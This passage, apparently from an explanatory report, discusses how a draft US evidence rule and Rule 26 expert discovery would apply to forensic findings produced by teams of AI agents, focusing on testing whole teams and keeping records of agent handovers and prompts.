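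The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could take the expert's place only in exceptional circumstances. The party presenting the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. A note to the draft advises courts to consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the result.

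These questions are useful for a team of agents, but the draft treats the output as the product of one process. In the price list example, tests might show that one agent copies times accurately and another writes reports faithful to its input. The team could still produce a false finding because the error arises between those tasks, so a court would need tests of the whole team and a record of each handover. The rule would not apply if an examiner testified about the finding, though Rule 702 would then let the court ask the same questions.

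Pre-trial disclosure rules may give laboratories a more immediate reason to keep such records. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that in US civil cases, the other side can often demand the prompts an expert gave to an AI system, the files the expert uploaded and the responses. Courts interpret the "facts or data considered" by an expert broadly, and one court treated a prompt used to filter documents much like a search protocol. But agents in a team write many of the prompts for one another, and it is unclear whether an expert has "considered" messages they may never have read. A laboratory that deletes these messages may be unable to show how a recorded access at 02:14 became a claim that the suspect opened the file.
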